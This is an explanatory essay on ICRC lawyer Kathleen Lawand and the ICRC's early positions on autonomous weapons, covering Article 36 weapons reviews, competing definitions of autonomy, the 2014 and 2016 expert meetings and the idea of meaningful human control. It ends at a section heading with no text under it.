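# Kathleen Lawand and the ICRC's Early Positions on Autonomous Weapons

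## Kathleen Lawand and the legal review of new weapons

Kathleen Lawand is an international lawyer who headed the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) from 2012 to 2020. The ICRC is a Geneva-based humanitarian body that promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought. During Lawand's tenure, governments began to discuss autonomous weapons, roughly those that select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC already had a partial answer in states' duty to check whether the law allows the use of a new weapon before they field it. Lawand had been the principal author of the ICRC's 2006 handbook on how to carry out these reviews.

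Lawand has been a member of the Québec Bar since 1990 and took a master's degree in public international law at the London School of Economics in 1995, according to the University of Geneva's *Ms Kathleen Lawand*. Lawand then held legal posts at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the UN refugee agency, and joined the ICRC in 2000. The ICRC's *Kathleen Lawand*, a short staff biography, lists postings to India, West Africa and Afghanistan and a period as head of the lawyers who advise the ICRC's field operations. As head of the arms unit, Lawand led ICRC delegations in the negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty and the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and at the UN expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to *Ms Kathleen Lawand*, a profile at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, where Lawand later became a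 fellow.

Most ICRC papers on autonomous weapons from these years carry no personal name and state the institution's position. According to the GCSP, Lawand "oversaw the development and promotion" of such positions. Lawand was therefore responsible for them, but this does not show that Lawand wrote them or privately agreed with them. The ICRC also described Lawand's talk at a London conference in April 2016 as a presentation of the ICRC's views. The 2006 handbook is the clearest case of personal authorship, though the ICRC published even that text as its own.

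### The rules a reviewer applies

Three rules of IHL govern attacks:

- **Distinction:** fighters may target only military objectives. They may shell an ammunition depot but not the school down the road.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive for the military gain. Flattening a crowded market to destroy one supply truck would break this rule.
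- **Precautions:** attackers must take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, for instance by waiting to bomb a factory until the workers have gone home.

All three call for a judgement about a particular place and moment, and in ordinary warfare a commander on the spot makes it.

The Martens Clause, from the Hague Convention of 1899, supplements these rules. Under the clause, people in war remain protected by custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology. Lawyers still disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal.

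States also ban or restrict particular weapons by treaty. One forum for this is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which consists of a general framework and separate protocols on mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other subjects. Its member states decide by consensus, so a single objector can hold up a new rule. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

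### Article 36 and the 2006 guide

The duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The drafters left open how a state should do this. Sweden and the United States had already set up formal reviews in 1974, but few other states followed.

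The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006) was meant to fill that gap. The title page lists Lawand as principal author, with contributions from Robin Coupland and Peter Herby, two colleagues in the arms unit. Lawand, Coupland and Herby explain that the project grew out of an expert meeting the ICRC hosted in January 2001. In December 2003, an international conference of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations gave it a mandate of sorts by agreeing that all new weapons should undergo "rigorous and multidisciplinary review". Government experts from ten countries commented on drafts. The *International Review of the Red Cross* printed the guide in December 2006, in the same issue as an article by Lawand alone, "Reviewing the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare".

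Lawand and colleagues argue that the duty to review new weapons "arguably" binds even states that never joined the protocol. No state may use illegal weapons, so a state that takes this seriously has to find out which of its weapons are illegal. The logic is appealing, but the states that matter most here have not accepted it as law. Russell Buchan, a professor of international law, reports that the United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law (the unwritten law that binds all states). Israel praises reviews but does not call them obligatory. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, finds a narrower duty in the general obligation to "respect and ensure respect" for IHL. On that reading, every state must review a weapon before fielding it, but the review need not begin when the weapon is first studied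 and need only assess compliance with IHL.

The guide defines "weapon" broadly, covering lethal and non-lethal arms, whether custom-built or bought off the shelf. A decades-old rifle counts as new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, and so does an old system after a modification that alters its function. "Method" means how forces will use the weapon under their doctrine and rules of engagement. Reviewers have to consider the weapon and method together, because a bomb that is lawful against a desert airbase may be unlawful in a city. They need only consider normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

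"Means" has turned out to be a flexible term. Buchan applies it to equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. This includes Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to mark suspected fighters as potential targets, even though people made the final decisions. It does not include software for mapping terrain or navigating a ship.

The reviewer then works through the law in a fixed order:

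1. Does a treaty binding the state, or customary law, ban or restrict this particular weapon? Poison, chemical and biological weapons, expanding bullets and blinding lasers all fail here.
2. If there is no specific ban, would the expected use comply with the general rules? These prohibit unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons, excessive civilian harm, and widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.
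3. If no relevant rule exists, does the weapon offend against the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience?

Legal argument alone cannot settle these questions, so the guide lists the evidence reviewers should have: a full technical description of the weapon, figures on its accuracy and failure rates, and the size of the area it affects. They should also know what wounds it causes, how many victims are likely to die, and whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the rest. The guide recommends involving doctors, engineers and environmental experts alongside the lawyers. Of the six states that had shared their procedures with the ICRC, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used a committee, while Australia and the United States gave the job to a single senior official who consulted specialists.

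Because weapons are expensive, their legal review should start early. A state that develops its own weapon should review the concept, then the prototypes, and finish before it signs a production contract. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and may not rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's conclusion. If the reviewer rejects the weapon, the purchase should stop "as a matter of law". The reviewer can also approve the weapon subject to conditions, which then go into the rules of engagement, or send it back for redesign.

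### A sentry gun under review

Suppose a state wants to buy a sentry gun for a border post. It is a machine gun on a tower, with cameras and software that decides which approaching people are enemy fighters and fires on them without human approval. In a paper for the CCW meeting of April 2016, the ICRC (2016) noted that the sentry weapons then in service, unlike this one, apparently still left the decision to fire to a remote operator.

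The tower is clearly a weapon, and its cameras and software are part of it because it cannot attack without them. It is also new for this buyer, even if the manufacturer's own army has used it for years. The bans on specific weapons do not prohibit it, since no treaty in the guide's list mentions autonomous guns and the ammunition is ordinary. The rule against unnecessary suffering does not prohibit it either, because a bullet from the tower wounds in the same way as one from a soldier's rifle.

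Distinction is much harder. The software has to distinguish a fighter from a shepherd carrying a rifle, and recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. Proportionality and precautions are harder still. The guide treats these as rules that commanders typically apply case by case in the field, and has the reviewer assess only whether the weapon is *capable* of lawful use in foreseeable situations. That division of labour works for a mortar because somebody looks at the target before firing, but nobody does so with the sentry gun. Some of the commander's judgement is built into the software, so the reviewer must assess it months or years in advance.

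Under the guide's wording, the Martens Clause applies when no other rule covers the weapon, so a defender of the gun could reply that the general rules already cover it. The ICRC gave the clause a larger role in its 2016 paper, asking whether humanity and public conscience would allow machines to make life-and-death decisions at all, whether or not they could comply with IHL. Buchan accepts that such a freestanding test would powerfully constrain weapons that target people autonomously, but finds no support for it in state practice and prefers to use the clause to help interpret other rules. The United States told the CCW in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. One state's reviewer might therefore reject the gun under the clause while another's might not consider the clause at all.

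The most likely outcome is conditional approval. Buchan gives a similar example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians much better at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to those conditions, in which it performs well. The sentry gun might be approved only for daylight use in a fenced strip that civilians cannot enter, with a soldier watching the screen who has a switch to stop the gun.

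### The testing problem

Those conditions depend on good testing. According to the ICRC's 2016 paper, a reviewer must fully understand the weapon and foresee its effects, and if the weapon takes over targeting, the review requires "a very high level of confidence" that it can do so lawfully. But there were no standard methods or protocols for testing such weapons, and no agreement on how reliable or predictable a weapon must be to pass.

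The missing standard matters because the same error rate can cause very different harm in different places. If the sentry gun mistakes one civilian in a hundred for a fighter in trials, the error may never harm anyone on a sealed strip that no civilian ever enters. Beside a village path that 500 civilians use each week, the same gun would fire on about five of them every week. A reviewer therefore learns very little from "99% accurate" without knowing where the gun will be used and who will be there. The trial figure also depends on whom the testers sent past the cameras.

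The ICRC distinguished between systems on similar grounds. A stationary system with one task, a narrow type of target and an uncluttered environment, such as some missile defences, may be predictable enough for a reviewer to approve, while a mobile system that searches for varied targets across a wide area may not be. The sentry gun falls between the two because it is stationary and has one task, but its targets are people. The more predictable systems also make up a good part of current practice. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) described autonomous weapons as generally operating against objects such as missiles, radars and warships where civilians are absent, and warned that states were loosening those limits.

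Machine learning makes prediction harder. Buchan points out that developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Training data may not reflect battlefield conditions, and an enemy can disguise a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer, who should impose strict limits or refuse approval if they fail.

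Under the guide, a modification that alters a weapon's function requires a new review. This rule is easy to apply when an engineer makes the modification, but if a sentry gun keeps learning after approval, retraining itself every night on the day's footage, it is not obvious when it becomes a different weapon. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, and rejects the continuous review that some states and scholars favour. Australia has said it will extend reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance to cyber weapons, which also change after release. The literature on the question is growing, and some of it builds on Lawand's work. According to *Crossref Citations*, a 2023 paper by Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad on weapons that learn in the field cites her 2006 article.

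The gap in testing has only partly closed since 2016. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a set of good practices for legal reviews to the CCW's expert group, and in 2024 Australia published its own review guide. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) announced its *Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026), a collection of realistic air, land and naval scenarios with questions about IHL compliance for each. Shared scenarios would at least let two governments assess their weapons using the same questions, but they set no common test protocol or pass mark. The ICRC (2019) spoke of supporting states with an updated guide, but Buchan (2026) still works from the 2006 edition.

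In the ICRC's view, a state is legally responsible if it uses an autonomous weapon that it has not adequately tested or reviewed, though that may be little comfort to the people the weapon harms.

### National, mostly secret, and rare

Critics would object to relying on reviews even if the testing problem were solved. Article 36, a British organisation named after the provision, made the most thorough case in a briefing paper for the April 2016 CCW meeting. It welcomed better reviews but argued that they could not settle the question of autonomous weapons. Only a state thinking of acquiring such a weapon would review it. That state need not publish the result, or even reveal that a review took place, and no international body checks the work. Some states consider human rights law in their reviews and others do not, so the same weapon could pass in one country and fail in another. The organisation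 added that it knew of no evidence that a review had ever stopped a problematic weapon.

Article 36 was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and wanted a ban, so it had a reason to play down reviews, but most of its factual points hold up. Buchan, who is not campaigning for a ban, agrees that secrecy breeds inconsistency and makes people doubt that states review weapons rigorously, or at all. The secrecy has exceptions. The 2006 guide records that most American reports were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests, and that Swedish ones fell under a similar law. The ICRC has never pressed for full disclosure. On its law and policy blog, it insists that states share their review processes, "not necessarily the outcomes".

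Few states are known to have procedures for reviewing new weapons. In 2006 six states had given the ICRC their procedures, while France and the United Kingdom said that they carried out reviews but did not hand over the instructions. The NGO Article 36 put the figure at under thirty in 2016. Buchan, relying on The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), gives fewer than twenty. These figures include only the states that outsiders know about, so the apparent drop probably does not reflect a real decline. The treaty has more than 170 parties, so even the highest figure suggests that most of them ignore a binding obligation.

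Lawand was more hopeful. The London talk, reported in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*, came a week after the CCW meeting, at the annual gathering of a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control. Lawand said states were paying "unprecedented levels of attention" to a duty that had been "under-implemented", and called this a "very positive spin-off" of the CCW talks. Lawand also asked states to be more open about their new weapons, so that others could learn from systems already in use.

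This seems right as a description of the CCW discussions. Several governments had raised legal reviews there, and six had outlined their own procedures in 2015. But this attention did not quickly change practice. In its 2017 progress report on weapons, the ICRC described progress on rigorous reviews as "slow", despite the issues that new technologies had raised. Two years later, it wrote that the discussions had provided an opportunity to highlight reviews, but that "challenges remain".

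Lawand was optimistic about getting more states to do reviews. The exchange makes the ICRC seem further from its critics than it was on whether reviews would be enough. In its April 2016 paper, the ICRC acknowledged the low level of implementation and treated national reviews as a complement to international talks. Even with more reviewers and better tests, the official reviewing the sentry gun would still lack an agreed answer to how much human control over the gun the law requires. Article 36 saw this as the decisive flaw, because without such an answer national reviewers have no shared basis for their decisions. The ICRC proposed that states work out that answer together at the CCW while strengthening their reviews.

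## What the ICRC counted as an autonomous weapon, and whether one could obey the law

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in a 2011 report, which asked states to consider the legal, ethical and social issues before developing or deploying them. The report distinguished "automated" weapons, which detect a set type of target and fire at it by themselves, from "autonomous" ones, which can "learn or adapt" as circumstances change. A truly autonomous weapon would need artificial intelligence capable of implementing IHL. Under the 2011 definitions, the ICRC was mostly worried about machines that did not yet exist. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the ICRC's full report of an expert meeting that year, reprints both definitions.

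In 2013, the ICRC was still considering its position on fully autonomous weapons and consulting others on the legal implications, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*. An ICRC representative attended the campaign's first conference in London that April as an observer.

### The Geneva meeting of March 2014

From 26 to 28 March 2014 the ICRC gathered government experts from 21 states and 13 independent experts in Geneva. The states included the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and South Korea. The experts met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Eight speakers later provided summaries of their talks for publication, so readers can still tell who held which view in the main disagreements.

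Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots might one day spare more civilians than soldiers do. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, replied in effect that for the foreseeable future nobody could guarantee that robots would comply with IHL. Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, thought that most objections of principle either misread IHL or applied equally to other weapons. Christof Heyns, a law professor who had written a UN report on lethal robots the year before, asked who would be held responsible for unlawful deaths.

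Lawand chaired two of the five sessions, one on existing and new weapons and one on ethics and human oversight. Neil Davison, Nathalie Weizmann and Isabel Robinson, all from her unit, drafted the background paper. It contains the most detailed legal reasoning the ICRC had yet published on these weapons, but the ICRC attached a warning that the paper did not necessarily represent its own positions.

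In its summary of the meeting, the ICRC (2014) recorded agreement that IHL governs these weapons, that humans should keep control over selecting and attacking targets, and that the technology of the day could not produce a "fully autonomous" weapon that makes complex decisions and adapts to its surroundings. Participants disagreed about whether technology ever would and whether existing law was enough, and few could say what "meaningful" human control would consist of. The ICRC cautioned that any agreement it reported was only a sense of the views of those who spoke. It presented the highlights at the CCW's own meeting of experts on 13 May (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2014).

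### Autonomy in the critical functions

For the meeting, the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can independently select and attack targets. The definition depended on autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets, regardless of the weapon's other capabilities. The background paper focused on these functions because one weapon may combine remote control, automation and autonomy, so a single scale from "remote-controlled" to "autonomous" reveals little about whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The paper also set aside the 2011 distinction between automated and autonomous weapons, since both select targets within the limits of their programming and differ only in how much freedom they have. According to the ICRC, Lawand used the same definition in her 2016 London talk.

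Four weapons show where the line falls:

- **A remotely piloted drone.** Armed drones of the time could take off, land and navigate with little help, but a distant operator chose the target and fired. They fall outside the definition. New software that let the aircraft choose its own targets would bring them inside.
- **A missile-defence gun.** The Phalanx, a 20 mm gun on warships, detects, tracks and fires at incoming threats by itself while a sailor watches and can override it. It falls inside, because the ICRC's definition covers weapons with or without human oversight.
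- **A loitering munition.** The Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. It searches an area for radar emissions and attacks the source. It falls inside too, since the people who launch it choose the area but not the particular radar.
- **A homing munition.** Some missiles fly to a set location, switch on their own sensors and find a target there. The background paper treats these as having some autonomy in target selection. A bomb that steers by GPS to coordinates somebody has chosen does not, because it cannot pick anything else.

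Some weapons can easily be switched into an autonomous mode. The Samsung SGR-A1 sentry gun apparently has one mode in which it identifies a target but attacks only if a remote operator authorises it, and another in which it attacks without authorisation.

### The American and British alternatives

Only the United States and the United Kingdom had published policies by 2014, and they used quite different definitions. A US Department of Defense directive of November 2012 sorted weapons by the human role. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon selects and engages targets without human input after activation. A *supervised autonomous* weapon does the same, but an operator can stop it.

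British doctrine defined autonomy far more narrowly. It classed a system that follows pre-defined rules with predictable results as "automated", and required an autonomous one to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". None of the four weapons above would qualify as autonomous under that definition.

| Weapon | ICRC, 2014 | United States, 2012 | United Kingdom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
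| Remotely piloted drone | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous if it carries GPS-guided bombs | Not autonomous |
| Missile-defence gun | Autonomous | Supervised autonomous | Automated |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automated |
| Homing munition that finds its target after launch | Some autonomy in target selection | Semi-autonomous | Automated |

The ICRC and Washington disagree mainly about what counts as selecting a target, as the homing munition shows. If an officer sends a missile to destroy any tank in a particular field, the American view is that the officer has selected a target by choosing a specific group. On the ICRC's reasoning, the missile makes the final selection, and the officer will not know if a different vehicle has driven into the field since launch.

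The US directive set different limits for each of these labels. Semi-autonomous weapons could use lethal force in attack or defence, while supervised ones could do so only in local defence and could not select people as targets. Unsupervised weapons were limited to non-lethal uses such as jamming electronics. Weapons meant for any other use needed special approval before development and again before fielding.

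The United Kingdom promised that weapons would "always be under human control" and that it would not permit their autonomous release. The promise about autonomous release concerned machines nobody had, so the policy was less strict than it sounded beside the American one. British speakers explained that, for existing automated weapons, human control could mean that a person had set the parameters beforehand, a standard that a gun choosing its own targets could meet.

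### Why include weapons already in service?

The ICRC wanted the discussion to cover existing weapons as well as future robots, because existing weapons were the only evidence available. Militaries had already decided where to tolerate autonomy, mostly in fixed defensive systems that attacked objects in sparsely populated places. The participants identified the factors behind those decisions, including the type of target, how cluttered the surroundings are, how far the weapon can move and how long it stays active.

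It would also mean disregarding past accidents. In 2003 a US Patriot battery in Iraq shot down friendly fighter jets after mistaking them for incoming rockets. Military researchers blamed excessive automation and operators who trusted it too much. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned in its automatic mode during an exercise and killed nine soldiers, although an inquiry attributed this to a mechanical failure.

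One objection is that this class is too broad to be useful. It includes both the guns that serve as a ship's last defence against missiles and a hypothetical robot infantryman, so a state that banned the whole class would have to stop using those guns. Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, did not count such guns as fully autonomous, because they repeat a small set of defined actions under constant human supervision. Peter Lee, a lecturer in military ethics at Portsmouth, likewise told the meeting that no autonomous weapons existed, though other speakers there described some that were in use.

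The ICRC used its definition to identify weapons that states should examine, not to list weapons to prohibit, so the objection is not decisive. It reserved its strongest criticism for a much smaller group. In a later CCW statement, it said that a weapon beyond human control would be "unlawful by its very nature". In March 2019 it described "fully autonomous" weapons in similar terms, as unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space.

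The ICRC's definition is so broad that knowing a weapon meets it barely helps in judging whether the weapon is acceptable. The British alternative seems worse, because nobody has a test for when a machine "understands" intent, so a government could keep denying that its weapons do.

### Could a machine apply the rules?

The legal doubt in the 2014 papers comes down to a short argument:

1. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions require qualitative judgements about context.
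2. Machines could not make such judgements.
3. A weapon that chose its own targets could therefore comply only in simple settings, if at all.

The opening premise is most convincing where legal status depends on circumstances. A tank is a military objective almost anywhere, and software can match its shape and size. A school becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at that moment. People are even harder to classify, since a police officer or a hunter may carry a gun and wear a uniform without being a lawful target. Civilians who join the fighting lose protection, but only while they are participating. Under the ICRC's test, an act counts as participation only if it would directly cause harm and was meant to support one side against the other, and a camera cannot detect that intent.

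Sassòli countered that IHL requires an objective assessment of facts, and that military manuals that refer to subjective judgement may only describe an unfortunate reality. He would have liked states to agree on a formula for proportionality, which might also help human commanders. He said the most serious IHL argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous for long periods was that military advantage keeps changing. The advantage of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on the commander's plans and the course of the battle, so even a perfectly programmed weapon would need constant updates.

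The experts of 2014 had plenty of evidence of machines' limits. Sharkey reported that automatic target recognition worked for tanks in the desert and ships at sea but was unreliable in cluttered scenes. Darren Ansell, an aerospace engineer, described how errors build up as a robot classifies what it sees, infers what is happening, and plans a response. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time. The best-performing software was also often unpredictable, and regulators had no way to certify it for safety-critical uses such as releasing weapons.

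Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if the weapon itself must make the judgement. An officer who switches on a Phalanx in an empty stretch of sea has already weighed proportionality, so the weapon does not have to. Several participants accepted that weapons with simple tasks in predictable places could comply for this reason, while others doubted that armies, let alone armed groups, would keep them to such places.

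### The more careful machine

Arkin's reply started from the poor record of human soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It has no anger or fear, and it need not share the human habit of distorting new information to fit existing beliefs. Arkin cited the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argued that if robots could eventually follow IHL better than soldiers do, using them would save civilians and might be a moral duty. Sassòli similarly suggested that it may be easier to get lawful conduct from an engineer in a peaceful workshop than from a frightened soldier.

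Arkin did not claim to have built such a machine. His laboratory's prototype had run only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily", in narrow situations and alongside soldiers. In the meantime, he supported a moratorium on deployment.

Several participants answered that a remotely operated weapon offers many of the same benefits. Its operator is also out of danger and free to wait. Comparing the robot with a lone soldier therefore overstates its advantages. Sharkey added that an enemy would soon learn to trick the software into striking the wrong targets. Arkin could still be right about what machines might achieve, but that would have to be tested by experiment.

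Some of the technical premises no longer hold. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist, told the meeting that chess programs could play only chess and that human-level machine reasoning was unlikely in the foreseeable future. Sharkey listed deliberative reasoning and applying varied experience to new tasks as human strengths. As of 2026, general-purpose AI models can switch between tasks they weren't individually programmed for, interpret cluttered images and solve research problems in mathematics, so it is no longer tenable to say flatly that machines cannot reason about context.

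Other premises have held up better. Skill at reasoning does not give a weapon information about its commander's plans or stop an enemy from feeding it false signals. Nor does it show how the weapon will behave in situations its testers never tried. The 2014 summary treated that unpredictability as a consequence of greater autonomy, and more capable software has not removed it.

### Duties that stay with people

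The ICRC also argued that IHL binds people, however sophisticated the weapon. Additional Protocol I addresses important precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an autonomous weapon can no more hold that duty than a rifle can. Those people remain answerable for the attack even if software does part of the work. When the CCW's formal group of government experts first met, in November 2017, the ICRC made this point central to its *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, insisting that the focus stay on human obligations and responsibilities.

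Better AI can weaken the technical argument but not the legal one, because even a weapon that identified every combatant correctly would not be the party with legal obligations.

Sassòli fully agreed that IHL addresses only human beings, but still concluded that those humans could be far away and could decide well before the attack, provided they set the parameters, made sure the robot kept to them and gave it the information it needed. The argument therefore establishes that humans must judge an attack, but not how specific their judgement must be. It leaves open whether an officer can approve a whole category of strikes in advance or somebody must assess each one as it happens.

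### The ICRC's case in 2025 and 2026

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026 with an executive summary and editorial updates, addresses that question directly. Its definition is still broad. A person activates the weapon, which then applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon need not use AI, and even a landmine counts as a rudimentary case. The paper excludes software that only advises people on targets, such as the Lavender system.

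The ICRC's legal reasoning starts from users' duty to decide whether an attack is lawful. Users do not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where, and their last chance to judge is when they activate it. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that views differ. So before activating the weapon, users must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. They can make that judgment only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

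An officer who sends a radar-hunting munition over a known air-defence battery for ten minutes can find out which radars are there and whether anyone lives beside them. If the same munition circles over a province for six hours, it may detect a radar at a civilian airport, or a military one that the enemy has parked next to a clinic. The munition is just as accurate over the province, but the officer can no longer foresee what it will hit.

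For the same reason, the ICRC distinguishes between kinds of target. Warships and tanks are military objectives by nature, so their status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. A civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does so, and an hour later a similar truck may be carrying fleeing families. A person's status can change within seconds, and a sensor may have difficulty telling a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands from one who is about to aim it.

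The paper also implies that Arkin's benchmark, outperforming the average soldier, is too low, because the law requires all *feasible* precautions. If an army has another weapon that would let a person call off the strike and so reduce civilian harm, it may have to use that one, however good the autonomous weapon's record is.

The main complaint about AI in 2014 was that machines were too crude. Perhaps the biggest change since then is that the ICRC now worries at least as much that they are too opaque. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, they cannot direct it at a specific military objective, and the ICRC regards such a weapon as indiscriminate by nature. It suspects this applies to machine-learning weapons whose functioning changes after activation, and to complex swarms whose behaviour users can predict only as probabilities.

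Artillery fire also involves probabilities, but shells scatter around a point that an officer chose, whereas with a swarm, even what it attacks may be uncertain. The comparison with artillery is stronger for systems that have stopped learning and that engineers have tested thousands of times in the relevant conditions. An officer might reasonably rely on those tests without being able to explain every output.

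The ICRC has not fully separated its two arguments. Its case against using these weapons on people relies partly on the claim that nobody can reduce judgements about surrender or participation in hostilities to values in a target profile. That claim fits weapons with hand-written rules better than weapons trained on millions of examples. A trained system might pick up cues that no programmer could write down, though the ICRC also objects to systems whose workings are opaque. If developers could show that such a system reliably recognised surrender under battlefield conditions, this part of the ICRC's case would weaken, but a human would still have to answer for the decision to switch it on.

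## Human control over the use of force

Holding people responsible for every attack requires deciding how closely they must control the weapon. When governments first discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW in May 2014, many used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the NGO Article 36 had introduced the year before. The ICRC agreed with the underlying idea but found the phrase unclear, and spent the next two years turning it into a list of conditions.

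On the eve of the meeting the ICRC announced that Lawand would present its points, and quoted Lawand as calling "the potential absence of human control" over identifying and attacking targets the central issue. The ICRC statement of 13 May has almost the same sentence, so on this point Lawand and the institution used the same words. It put six questions to governments:

1. Which weapons should the discussion cover?
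2. What is "meaningful human control", is the required level the same in all circumstances, and how would armies put it into practice?
3. What can states learn from weapons already in service?
4. How can a weapon comply with IHL if it becomes less predictable as it becomes more autonomous?
5. Are these weapons necessary, or could armies do the same tasks by remote control?
6. Are they ethically acceptable?

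The ICRC suggested examining existing weapons to find a definition of control, rather than offering its own. It asked states to share their legal reviews of those weapons.

Delegates from 87 countries attended. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, a report by disarmament campaigners, described meaningful human control as the main common ground, though some delegations told the chair that the concept needed further study. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who had spoken at the ICRC's meeting that March, said in the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* that there was still "a long way to go" even on shared definitions.

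By April 2015 the ICRC saw broad agreement among states that humans should keep control over selecting and attacking targets. It asked states to settle which types of control were needed, in which situations, and at which stage: programming, deployment or the attack itself. It also asked states that already had autonomous weapons to describe the limits they placed on them.

### The Versoix meeting

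The ICRC held a second expert meeting on 15 and 16 March 2016 in Versoix, near Geneva, with representatives of 20 states and 14 independent experts. The meeting's summary does not name the speakers, but the ICRC also published papers by several of them, so some are easy to identify.

One speaker, evidently Richard Moyes of Article 36, set out what meaningful control over an individual attack would require. Users need information about the military objective and the surroundings, an understanding of the technology and how it will behave there, and the ability to exercise judgement and act in time. Somebody must also be accountable. The speaker worried that "attack" would be interpreted more and more broadly. IHL requires a human judgement for each attack, so if an army could treat a week of hunting for targets across a province as a single attack, one judgement would cover all of it.

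The next speaker, evidently the researcher Merel Ekelhof, looked for human control in the earlier planning process that NATO forces follow. Before anyone switches on an autonomous weapon, people have developed the targets, chosen the weapon for the task and limited where and when it may operate. The last step may be automatic even though humans dominate the process as a whole.

These accounts are broadly consistent when planners have already studied the target. They conflict when the weapon searches for its own target, because planners cannot study an object before it is found. Participants at the meeting did not settle whether an attack begins when a person activates the weapon or only when the weapon uses force. The ICRC noted the uncertainty in a footnote, and by 2025 it had taken the position that an attack begins at activation.

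### Three stages, five elements

The ICRC drew on these discussions in its paper for the CCW meeting of April 2016, the ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016). Humans can exercise control at three stages:

1. **Development:** engineers design and program the weapon.
2. **Activation:** a commander or operator decides to use it in a particular setting.
3. **Operation:** the weapon selects and attacks targets.

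Humans clearly control the development and activation of autonomous weapons. The ICRC asked whether this control could make up for little or no control during operation, and left the question open.

The Mark 60 CAPTOR, a weapon described at Versoix, is a torpedo in a capsule tethered to the seabed. It launches when its sensors match a submarine to a stored signature. Nobody can communicate with it once it is in place, so people control it only through the stored signatures, the choice of location and any time limit. Some sea mines shut themselves down after a set number of weeks, while others stay active until their batteries run out. One participant thought the sea suited autonomy because it was less cluttered than land, but another replied that it was filling up with scientific and industrial craft. Early control may be enough for such a weapon while the assumptions behind it hold, but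 nobody can revise them if conditions change after the weapon is in place.

The ICRC listed five elements that others had suggested as a starting point for defining control:

- the weapon's predictability in the circumstances where its users expect to use it
- its reliability in those circumstances
- human intervention during development, activation and operation
- knowledge of how the weapon functions and of the place where it will operate
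- accountability afterwards

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A speaker at Versoix said that Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, was almost 90% effective but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. That percentage measures reliability, but it does not help an officer foresee which aircraft the system will misidentify, or when.

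The ICRC's list is weak as a test because it sets no threshold for any element and does not explain whether strength in one can offset weakness in another. For example, it leaves unclear whether human control is sufficient when a weapon is highly reliable and its commander fully accountable, but nobody can intervene. Still, the elements are easier to debate than the word "meaningful", and the ICRC offered them as "avenues for future work".

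### A fixed gun and a roaming one

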